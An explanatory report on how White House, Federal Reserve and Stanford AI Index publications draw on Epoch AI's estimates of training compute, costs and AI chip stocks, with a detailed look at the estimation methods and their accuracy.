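# How government and intergovernmental AI reports rely on Epoch AI's figures

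## What Epoch AI is and why officials use its figures

Epoch AI is a small nonprofit research organisation that estimates how much computing power, hardware and money go into artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build the leading AI systems publish little of this information, so officials often use Epoch AI's estimates. Its figures now appear in White House and Federal Reserve publications, in Stanford University's annual statistical report on AI, and in an international scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety.

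In January 2026, the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) put the American share of the world's "compute capacity for AI" at about 74 percent. ("Compute" means computing power.) Its footnotes for the figure cite only a short web article by Epoch AI and an Epoch AI paper, Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Both draw on a database of GPU clusters, which are large groups of specialised chips that work together. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) The paper reports that the United States accounted for about 75% of total performance "in our dataset". Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* page estimates that the dataset covers 10–20% of the world's capacity. The Council gave this coverage in a note under its chart but not in the sentence that states the figure. *The State of AI Competition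 in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), by a Federal Reserve economist, had used the same 74 percent three months earlier, also with the coverage in a note under the chart.

The omission may have done little harm. Epoch AI considers its sample broadly representative, and in October 2026 it published a second estimate from customs records. According to that estimate, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is almost the same as in the earlier estimate, but China's is about a third lower. Because Epoch AI made both estimates, their agreement on the American share is weaker support than agreement with an independent estimate would be.

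### Origin, size and datasets

Epoch AI grew out of a group of volunteers who began gathering data on hundreds of machine learning models in 2021, according to *Making sense of AI*, its page on its mission and history. The group became known for a 2022 paper on how much computation developers had used to train such models over the decades, which drew on data for more than 100 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*. The volunteers founded the organisation in April 2022. In its impact report for that year, Epoch reported 13 people, equal to nine full-time posts, and a single grant of $1.96 million. Rethink Priorities, a larger nonprofit, was its legal and financial host.

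Epoch AI became an independent nonprofit, with its own board, in early 2025. It reported having 21 full-time staff, spending about $5 million and raising $10.3 million that year (Epoch AI, 2026). Its *Funders* page lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, more than four times its 2025 spending. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, and some of the bodies that use its figures also pay for its advice.

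The organisation now keeps several linked datasets. The table lists those that matter most for official reports, as Epoch AI and its topic pages described them in the second half of 2026.

| Dataset | What it records | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Computation used in training, model size, training data, cost and hardware | 3,545 models in June 2026 |
| Machine learning hardware | Speed, price and other specifications of AI chips | Over 180 chips |
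| GPU clusters | Owner, location and speed of large groups of linked chips | Over 500 clusters; Epoch AI has marked it "deprecated" |
| AI chip sales | Estimated chips sold or delivered, by designer | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, from 2022 at the earliest |
| AI chip owners | Which companies hold those chips | Five large cloud and internet firms held about 71% in late 2025 |
| AI chip users | Computing power that leading developers use, whoever owns it | Five developers, among them OpenAI and Anthropic |
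| AI data centres | Location, power capacity and building schedule of very large sites | Satellite images and permit records |
| AI chip imports | Countries in which the chips end up | Since 2022; new in October 2026 |

Chip ownership and chip use need separate datasets because, as Epoch AI notes, most leading developers do not own the chips they train on. The two datasets will therefore give different figures for OpenAI's computing power.

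### Four terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is fifty times the 10²⁵ mark, which OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first to pass, in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Such figures are usually compute estimates, inferred from indirect evidence because the developer disclosed nothing. FLOP per second, by contrast, is a speed. The 74 percent above is a share of speed, so it describes what the machines could do. It doesn't show how much anyone used them or for what.

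A notable model is one that Epoch AI marks as important enough to belong in a select list. The current rules of Epoch AI admit a model that satisfies any one of several tests:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised task
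- comparable historical importance
- the judgement of Epoch AI's staff that it is as notable as the rest

The thresholds for two of these tests change over time. The citation threshold was 1,000 as recently as September 2025. The cost threshold is 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. If that model were Grok 4, which the Council of Economic Advisers, citing Epoch AI, says cost about $490 million, the threshold would be about $5 million. A count of notable models therefore depends on the rules and the staff's judgement on the date of the count.

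An H100-equivalent is a unit for expressing quantities of different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page calculates it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation works on low-precision numbers, which AI developers now commonly use. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

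The unit makes a mix of different chips easy to picture, but Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy because it relies on stated specifications and ignores memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's newer index for inference, the work of running a trained model, accounts for memory and communication. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the plain 8-bit measure grew 2.6-fold.

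### Why officials have few numbers of their own

Several of the most resource-intensive AI models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer come with a published parameter count, training dataset size or training duration, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the annual statistical report from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. (Parameters are the internal values a model learns in training, and their number is a rough measure of its size.) Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which the report says probably understates the real growth. Recorded training compute kept rising over the same years, because outsiders can estimate it without the developer's help, for example from the number of chips and how long they ran. This is partly why compute has become the main public measure of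 how big AI models are.

Statistical offices publish figures on the share of firms that use AI, but no equivalent figures on compute. For the share of firms using AI, Haag's note for the Federal Reserve uses figures from the US Census Bureau, Eurostat, Statistics Canada and the UK's Office for National Statistics. For compute, it uses Epoch AI, the market research firm Omdia, the Tony Blair Institute and Cloudscene, a directory of data centres.

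The size of the United States' lead over China depends heavily on the source. The lead is about 1.6 to 1 in Haag's figures for installed servers of every type, and more than 5 to 1 in Epoch AI's figures for AI clusters. It is reasonable to prefer the second ratio, because AI needs particular chips and general server counts are a poor guide to it. But this also leaves officials who want an AI-specific number with few sources. The best-known older list, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, relies on owners to report their own machines, and China stopped reporting in about 2023.

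A government may lack a number it badly wants. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 analysis from ChinaTalk, says the question in its title "remains unanswered" despite its importance for American export controls. It estimates the total separately from chip supply and chip demand, and both methods give roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but it trusts the result only to within a factor of ten. It also expresses the hope that the US government secretly keeps a better figure. The government might, but officials cannot cite a figure that has not been published.

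In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, argued that information about AI will by default stay with a few people close to the technology, while policymakers and journalists get a late and partial view. He knew of no other organisation in quite the same niche. Outsiders have said something similar about Epoch AI's data. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will pass various levels of training compute by 2028, uses Epoch AI's list of notable models and calls it the most comprehensive public dataset of its kind that the researchers knew of.

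### What makes the data easy to adopt

Officials use Epoch AI's data because they are easy to use as well as scarce. The data are free, and a Creative Commons Attribution licence lets anyone copy and republish them, including in print and commercially, as long as they credit the source. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) documentation page provides the full table of models as a spreadsheet that Epoch AI updates daily, along with definitions, a change log, a ready-made citation and a line of code that loads the data.

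Epoch AI's Data Insights are short web articles for readers who want a single fact, each presenting a chart and a conclusion. Epoch AI published 38 of them in 2025 and describes them as "accessible and citable sources". The Council of Economic Advisers got the 74 percent figure from one of them. The format is convenient but risky, because a hurried reader may repeat the headline without the disclaimer about coverage, which is on the database's own page.

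Reputation also helps, though this is harder to document. Epoch AI makes no official policy recommendations and says that it takes no side on whether AI progress is good. In a reply to Epoch AI's 2025 user survey, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI described the organization as "highly trusted by all camps", at least in federal policy circles in Washington. Epoch AI chose which replies to publish, so this is the view of a satisfied reader, but it is consistent with a Republican White House and the Federal Reserve both drawing on the same Epoch AI page.

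### How to measure dependence

One can roughly measure how much a document depends on Epoch AI by counting the charts that credit the organization and the references to its publications. It is more informative to count sole-source claims, which are quantitative statements that cite only Epoch AI's work as evidence. Second-hand citations need a separate note because they show readers another publisher's name for a number that came from Epoch AI.

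The Council of Economic Advisers' report serves as a trial. Epoch AI appears in the source lines of seven of its first thirteen charts, and in five of those it stands alone. Thirteen of the first 123 footnotes point to its work; five of these lead to Data Insights and three to its newsletter, where individual authors are free to speculate. The sole-source claims are these:

- Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.
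- Training compute has risen more than a billionfold since 2012.
- Training costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 to 2.5 a year, depending on the method.
- Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train.
- The price of AI output falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.
- The United States has about 74 percent of the world's AI compute.

Whether to count a seventh claim, that the AI revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were each growing more than threefold a year, is debatable. Its footnote cites only Epoch AI, but the chart beside it also credits newspapers.

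The second-hand citation in the report concerns large AI systems. The Council wrote that the United States had 154 of the world's 331 in 2024, and its footnote cites Our World in Data, a website that republishes statistics. Epoch AI supplied the count but is credited only in the chart's source line, so a search of the footnotes for "Epoch" would miss it.

Long documents tend to have more references than short ones, so shares are safer to compare than totals. Each footnote also counts equally, whether it supports a headline claim or, like one of the thirteen, only recommends further reading. A claim that cites only Epoch AI isn't necessarily doubtful, but if Epoch AI is wrong, no other source in the document would reveal the mistake.

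No count can establish whether a figure changed a decision. The Council would presumably have called the United States the leader in AI even if the figure had been 60 percent instead of 74. Epoch AI can also influence governments without being cited. In 2025 it consulted for the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office and briefed members of the US Congress, and Sevilla has said that some of its work for governments cannot be published. Others also use its methods as well as its numbers. ChinaTalk's writers did their own count of China's chips, but they counted in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's formula.

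## How the estimates are made and how accurate they are

Epoch AI has a training compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%. It copies some of these figures from the developers and estimates the rest using three methods, which it documents on a page called *Estimation*. It can multiply the number of chips by how long they ran, count the arithmetic operations needed to train a model of that size, or work backwards from the model's test scores. It prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the chip method usually involves a guess about how efficiently the chips ran.

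All three methods estimate the FLOP that went into the final version of a model, including the FLOP for any earlier model the developer built on. They exclude experiments and abandoned runs, which can be large. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) cites evidence that such runs can account for at least half of a model's total environmental footprint.

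### Chips and time

The formula is:

Training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its advertised top speed that a chip achieves in useful training arithmetic. Chips fall short of that speed because they wait for data from memory and from one another.

Epoch AI illustrates its method with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. It gave neither the number format nor the utilisation, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, in which a V100 can do 125 trillion operations per second, and 30% utilisation. Multiplying the chip's speed by the running time and the utilisation gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

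Missing inputs like these are common. Epoch AI knows the type of chip for 32% of the models it tracks, the number of chips for 23%, the training time for 15% and the utilisation for 2%. When it lacks the utilisation, it uses a value from similar models of the same period. In 2022 Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, but were unsure what was best. Epoch AI now gives 30–50% as the typical range for large training runs.

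Most reported values fall in that range. Nvidia reported 41–42% for its Nemotron-4 340B. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates about 49% for Meta's LLaMA 65B from the training speed that Meta published. If the true value lies between 30% and 50%, assuming 40% gives an error of at most a third, which is small compared with the other errors in this field.

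The number format can matter more. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format that developers commonly use for training, and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit format, according to NVIDIA, so assuming 8-bit for a model trained in 16-bit doubles the estimate. Epoch AI uses a language model to classify the formats and found a 4% error rate in a test on 192 models. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week, missing details about number format and chip settings could change the estimate fourfold.

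### Counting operations

The second formula ignores the hardware. For a dense language model, one in which every parameter works on every token, it is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, its tokens are counted each time. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the training algorithm works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

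The rule is an approximation that researchers outside Epoch AI also use. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) puts the true multiplier between 5 and 8 and uses 6. For other kinds of model, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer. For example, it estimates about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, took more than five million times as much.

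The rule can greatly overestimate compute for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the model. The correct parameter count is the number active for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the rule this way to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token, and gets 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, 31 times as much. The error is easy to make when a developer publishes only the total number of parameters or doesn't reveal that the model has this structure.

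### Llama 3.1 405B, both ways

Llama 3.1 405B is one of the few very large models for which anyone can do both calculations. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that the model is dense, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text in its main training stage. The operation count is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported.

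Meta also published its chip-hours in the model card, a fact sheet that Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces. The card gives 30.84 million hours on H100s for the 405B model. It also gives 39.3 million hours, but that is the total for three sizes of the model, and using it for the 405B model alone would overstate the compute by 27%. At the 16-bit peak speed, 30.84 million hours come to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two methods agree if utilisation was about 35%.

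| Method | Assumption | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count | 6 per parameter per token | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Operation count | Nvidia's detailed count | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips and time | 30% utilisation | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips and time | 35% utilisation | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips and time | 40% utilisation | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips and time | 50% utilisation | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports utilisation of 38–43% on Meta's clusters, so 35% looks slightly low. Part of the gap comes from the rule of six, which leaves out some of the attention calculation, the step in which the model relates each token to the others. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for each training sequence of 8,192 tokens, which gives 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the whole dataset and raises the utilisation estimate to about 38%. Interruptions may explain some of the rest, because chips that are waiting or repeating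 lost work still add to the chip-hours. Meta listed more than 400 interruptions, including 148 from faulty GPUs.

An estimate based only on chip-hours, assuming any utilisation from 30% to 50%, would have been at most 45% too high. The result is similar for Llama 2-70B, Meta's 2023 model, for which Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from chips and time and 8.4 × 10²³ from the operation count. Both methods work well when the developer publishes the inputs.

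### Inferring compute from test scores

For many closed models, the developer publishes neither set of inputs, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's performance instead. Models with more training compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard tests such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Using models whose compute it knows, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. Its estimate is the median across the benchmarks. If it knows something about the developer's hardware, it can combine that with the result.

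The main difficulty is that newer models get better scores from the same compute. Epoch AI therefore fits its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If the closed model is even more efficient, the estimate will be too high, which is why Epoch AI declined to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, estimated their compute from the remaining models, and compared the estimates with the known values. The Llama 3 models appear twice because Epoch AI left out the 405B model alone and then the whole family.

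| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B, with family | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
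| Llama 3 70B, with family | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B, with family | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is respectable for a method that uses no internal company information. But two of the models, Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, used less than 10²⁵ FLOP but were estimated to have used more, which matters to anyone who uses that figure as a threshold. The test also covers only models whose developers disclosed enough to check the estimates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may train differently, and the error for their models could be larger.

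The method also doesn't work for reasoning models, whose benchmark scores depend on the extra computation they spend on each answer as well as on training, so Epoch AI doesn't use it for them. Eight of the 33 models on its list of those at or above 10²⁵ FLOP have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For video models, which have no standard benchmarks, Epoch AI relied on user preference and on what it knew of the developer's hardware. It also named 22 models that it believes fall below 10²⁵ FLOP but couldn't rule out.

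### Confidence ratings and closed models

Epoch AI gives an entry one of three ratings when it can. According to its *Changelog*, each rating has stood for a 90% interval since June 2024, so about one true value in ten should fall outside the stated range.

| Rating | Range around the figure | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | The developer published the total, or everything except utilisation |
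| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | An important detail, such as the number format, is ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | Chips and time come from second-hand reports, or compute comes from benchmark scores |

The rating applies to the least certain of three entries: compute, parameters and dataset size. Compute is usually the least certain, but a model with a well-documented compute total can still get a poor rating if its dataset size is unknown. When Morand and colleagues copied the notable-models list in early 2025, 491 of its 897 entries were rated Unknown, 234 Confident, 103 Likely and 69 Speculative.

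The range is wider when the developer doesn't disclose training details, as with GPT-4. Epoch AI's table of *Compute-intensive models* lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for the model, and rates the estimate Speculative. Morand and colleagues obtained 57 million chip-hours from the same database, which is 95 days on 25,000 chips. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so running at full speed for that long would give 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate therefore implies a utilisation of about 33%. The formula is the same as for Llama, but the number of chips and the training time come from second-hand reporting.

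GPT-4's Speculative rating implies that its training compute was between 6.8 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range of almost a thousandfold. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 is much narrower, from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This interval is the better guide because Epoch AI calculated it specifically for GPT-4, while the rating is a broad category. The interval's lower end is still below 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4 was probably, but not certainly, the first model to exceed that amount.

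Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and rates the estimate Confident. It combined the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s with two statements by xAI, that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 used around 15 times as much as Grok 2. The rating seems generous because the first comparison depends on the GPT-4 estimate, which is rated Speculative. The cluster gives some separate support for the figure. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need about 136 days to do that much arithmetic.

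The range matters just as much for Grok 4, whose estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ often appears alone. If that estimate could be off by a factor of 3 either way, the true value would be between 1.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁷. If it could be off by a factor of 31, the true value could be as low as 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is less than the estimate for GPT-4. Readers who see only the central estimate can't tell which range applies. Epoch AI puts question marks on Speculative models in some of its charts, but these don't appear when a number is quoted in a sentence.

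The labels aren't always consistent between Epoch AI's own pages, either. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, "high-precision" in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP but Speculative in its database. According to the database note, the estimate is Speculative because the parameter count comes from a post on a Chinese investment forum and the token count from a statement that ByteDance used about 10% of 500 terabytes of data. The estimate for GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is also "high-precision" in the list but Likely in the database. Its parameter count comes from an outside guess for which Epoch AI's note records no source. Both estimates apply the rule of six correctly, but the numbers that went into it are weak.

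### Cost

Epoch AI derives most of its cost figures from hardware and training time. Its database defines training cost as "amortized hardware capex plus energy", in 2023 dollars. Epoch AI spreads the hardware's purchase price over its useful life, counts only the share the training run used, and adds the cost of electricity but not staff pay.

For Llama 2-70B, for example, Epoch AI gives a training cost of $1,102,561.19, which is far more precise than the method can justify, and 1.72 million chip-hours. That is about 64 cents per chip-hour. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, priced the chip time for its own V3 model at $2 an hour, as if it had rented the chips. At that price, Llama 2-70B would have cost $3.4 million. Both figures can be right, because the lower one is roughly what a developer pays if it owns its chips and keeps them busy, and the higher one is roughly what a newcomer pays to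 rent them.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Epoch AI's main paper on the subject, also used cloud rental prices as an alternative and estimated staff costs for a few models. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars, so an estimate without staff omits one of the two largest costs. The paper started with 796 notable models and narrowed them to the 276 that had a compute estimate and dated from October 2015 to the end of 2023. The main results use only 41 of these, each among the ten largest models by compute at its release.

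Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and from this Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For Mistral Large, a French model, it divided a known training cost by a cloud company's prices. Estimating cost from either of these compute figures would just reproduce the developer's own statement about cost.

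### Counting the world's chips

Epoch AI bases its estimates of how many AI chips exist on chip companies' revenue, which the companies publish, because they rarely publish the number of chips they sell. It splits a company's revenue from AI chips among chip types, using company filings and analyst reports, then divides each part by an estimated average price. It converts the resulting chip counts into H100-equivalents and adds them up over time.

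Prices are the weakest part of these estimates. If a company earns $30 billion from a chip that sells for about $30,000, it has sold a million, but if the true average price was $25,000, it has sold 1.2 million. Errors in the split between older and newer chips also matter, because each newer chip counts as several H100s. The method works best for Nvidia, which sells its chips to others and reports its sales. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, so there is often no sale to report and the evidence has to come from suppliers and analysts.

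Epoch AI's chip counts can be checked against its estimates of how many advanced wafers and how much packaging and high-speed memory the leading chip designers use, which limit how many chips they could have made. Its computing power estimates can also be checked against power capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, or about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Its formula for the power draw of a real H100, including its server and cooling, gives about 1.4 kilowatts. The two figures are close, but the site uses different chips and both figures come from Epoch AI.

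### Fitting a growth rate

Epoch AI estimates the growth rate of training compute by plotting the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and fitting a straight line. If the base-10 logarithm rises by 0.6 a year, compute grows by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, each year. To get a margin of error, Epoch AI refits the line to many new sets of models, each drawn at random from the original list with repeats allowed. The spread of the slopes gives the 90% interval.

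The answer depends on which models go in and on when the line starts.

| Growth per year | Models | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | Notable models | Since 2010 |
| 4- to 5-fold | Frontier models | After 2018 |
| About 5-fold (90% interval 4 to 6) | Frontier language models | Since 2020 |

"Frontier" usually means the few models with the most compute at the time of release. Epoch AI's database uses the top five, while the cost paper used the top ten. The 4.1 figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and has the same basis as the fourfold annual growth since 2010 in the Council of Economic Advisers' report. These figures don't contradict each other, but they aren't interchangeable. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, and sixfold annual growth multiplies it by about 7,800.

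A small sample can give a misleading growth rate. In 2018, OpenAI used data on around 15 models to estimate that the compute of the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Epoch AI's 2022 study *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used data on more than 120 models and found a doubling time of about six months since the early 2010s, or fourfold growth a year.

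The estimated growth rate also depends on the end date. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest estimate in the database grew about 5.0-fold a year. Measured to Grok 4 in July 2025, it grew 3.9-fold a year. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in the second half of 2026, so the rate measured to July 2026 is only 2.6-fold. Either growth has slowed or the largest runs have become harder to see, and the data can't show which. Epoch AI's fitted trend is steadier than these comparisons because it uses many models, but it can only include models for which someone has made an estimate. If the estimates for recent closed models were systematically too high, the fitted line would be too steep, and the interval would barely reflect the error.

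Epoch AI has checked the trend by splitting the growth after 2018 into larger clusters, faster chips and longer runs. The product of these three trends was close to the trend in compute, with no statistically significant difference. This is reassuring, but the check is not fully independent because Epoch AI calculated some of the compute figures from the same inputs. Epoch AI left out utilisation, a possible fourth factor, because only 22 of the models had a figure for it.

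In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that, with fourfold annual growth, the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP that year. No 2024 model with a numerical estimate in its later list reaches that level, but Grok 3, released seven weeks into 2025, exceeded it by a factor of more than four. This was a good forecast for a straight-line extrapolation, although the Grok 3 figure is itself an estimate.

### Checks against disclosed figures

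The best test of the methods would be to compare a published estimate with a figure the developer disclosed later. Llama 3.1 405B can't be used for this because Meta published the model's total at release. DeepSeek-V3 can't either, but it shows what an outsider with partial information would have estimated.

In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek gave 14.8 trillion training tokens, 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active for each token, and 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. Counting operations from the tokens and active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip-hours at the 16-bit peak speed give 9.9 × 10²⁴, so the two methods agree if utilisation was 33%, almost the same as for Llama. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, and utilisation against the 8-bit peak was only 17%. An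 estimator who knew the chips, hours and format and assumed the usual 40% would have got 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is 2.4 times too high but still within the range for a Confident rating. Both this estimate and the operation count are below 10²⁵ FLOP, and V3 is absent from Epoch AI's list of models at or above that threshold.

DeepSeek also put the cost of V3 at $5.576 million, which is the chip-hours multiplied by $2. DeepSeek stated that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It is a weak check on Epoch AI's method, because Epoch AI would have used the chips' amortised cost.

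The broadest outside check comes from Morand and colleagues at French universities, who used Epoch AI's database to study the environmental impact of training. For 119 models, they compared two estimates of chip-hours, one from the reported number of chips and training time, and the other from Epoch AI's compute figure and the chip's peak speed. Dividing the second by the first gives the implied utilisation, which was impossible (above 100%) or implausibly low (below 10%) for 19 models. Many of these were models that a developer had adapted from an earlier one, where the compute figure covered the original training and the hours covered only the adaptation. Other cases came from disagreements over a chip's peak speed. A utilisation of about 27% fitted the remaining 100 models and explained 98% of the variation.

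That 98% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the training runs differ in size by many orders of magnitude and an error of a factor of two or three barely affects the fit. The check is also partly circular, because Epoch AI calculated some of the compute figures from the reported hours and an assumed utilisation, often about 30%. The check does show that the database has few gross errors of the kind a wrong unit or a misplaced zero would cause. The 19 odd cases also show that an entry's compute and its training time may describe different things.

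Wang and colleagues tested the operation-count method by estimating the carbon emissions of training open models from compute, hardware and the local electricity supply, then comparing the results with developers' disclosures for 292 models. After they removed the most extreme errors, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed value and 82% were within a factor of three. The misses include errors in power use and electricity supply, so the compute estimates alone may be more accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B, they estimated 8,176 tonnes, while Meta disclosed 8,930, a figure that also appears in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). For Llama 3 70B, they estimated 1,010 tonnes against a disclosed 1,900.

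These checks all depend on developers having published some information about their models, and the models that interest governments most usually have the least. In an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, Epoch AI's researchers asked developers to report their compute routinely. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* page offers a calculator to make this easier. The response so far seems limited, as Epoch AI has recorded what share of the chips' peak speed was used in training for 63 of its 3,731 models.

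## The Stanford AI Index

Many officials and journalists first see Epoch AI's figures in Stanford University's annual AI Index, which reached its ninth edition in April 2026. Stanford's team gathers much of its data from other organisations, and the 2026 edition thanks seven of them by name, including Epoch AI, LinkedIn and McKinsey. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes itself in its introduction as "the most comprehensive, independently sourced picture of AI's trajectory that is available". The claim to independence is reasonable in one sense, since most of the figures on models and chips don't come directly from the companies that make them, but nearly all of those figures come from Epoch AI.

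### How many charts come from Epoch AI

The research chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), has 71 numbered charts, and 20 of them credit Epoch AI.

| Section of the chapter | Charts | Crediting Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | 17 | 14 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 4 | 4 |
| Data centres | 2 | 0 |
| Energy and environmental impact | 13 | 2 |
| Open-source software | 9 | 0 |
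| Publications | 13 | 0 |
| Patents | 7 | 0 |
| Authors and inventors | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 71 | 20 |

Twenty of the 71 charts (28%) credit Epoch AI, and 18 of those are among the 21 charts in the two sections on models and compute. The other three charts in those sections concern synthetic training data, a mathematics test and machine-written web pages, so every chart there that counts models, measures their size or compute, or totals the world's AI chips comes from Epoch AI. Elsewhere, the chapter uses Cloudscene for data centres, the International Energy Agency and academic researchers for much of the energy section, GitHub and Hugging Face for software, the OpenAlex database for publications, the European Patent Office for patents and the data company Zeki for people.

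The source lines slightly understate the Index's reliance on Epoch AI. Two other charts credit the AI Index itself but show carbon estimates that Stanford's team calculated partly from Epoch AI's data. The text also uses Epoch AI's work where there is no chart, such as its projection that developers could exhaust the supply of human-written training text between 2026 and 2032. One of the chapter's ten highlights compares a small open model with Grok 4, and the page it draws on links to Epoch AI's table for Grok 4's 3 trillion parameters. That number seems inconsistent with another highlight, which puts reported parameter counts near 1 trillion for the past three years.

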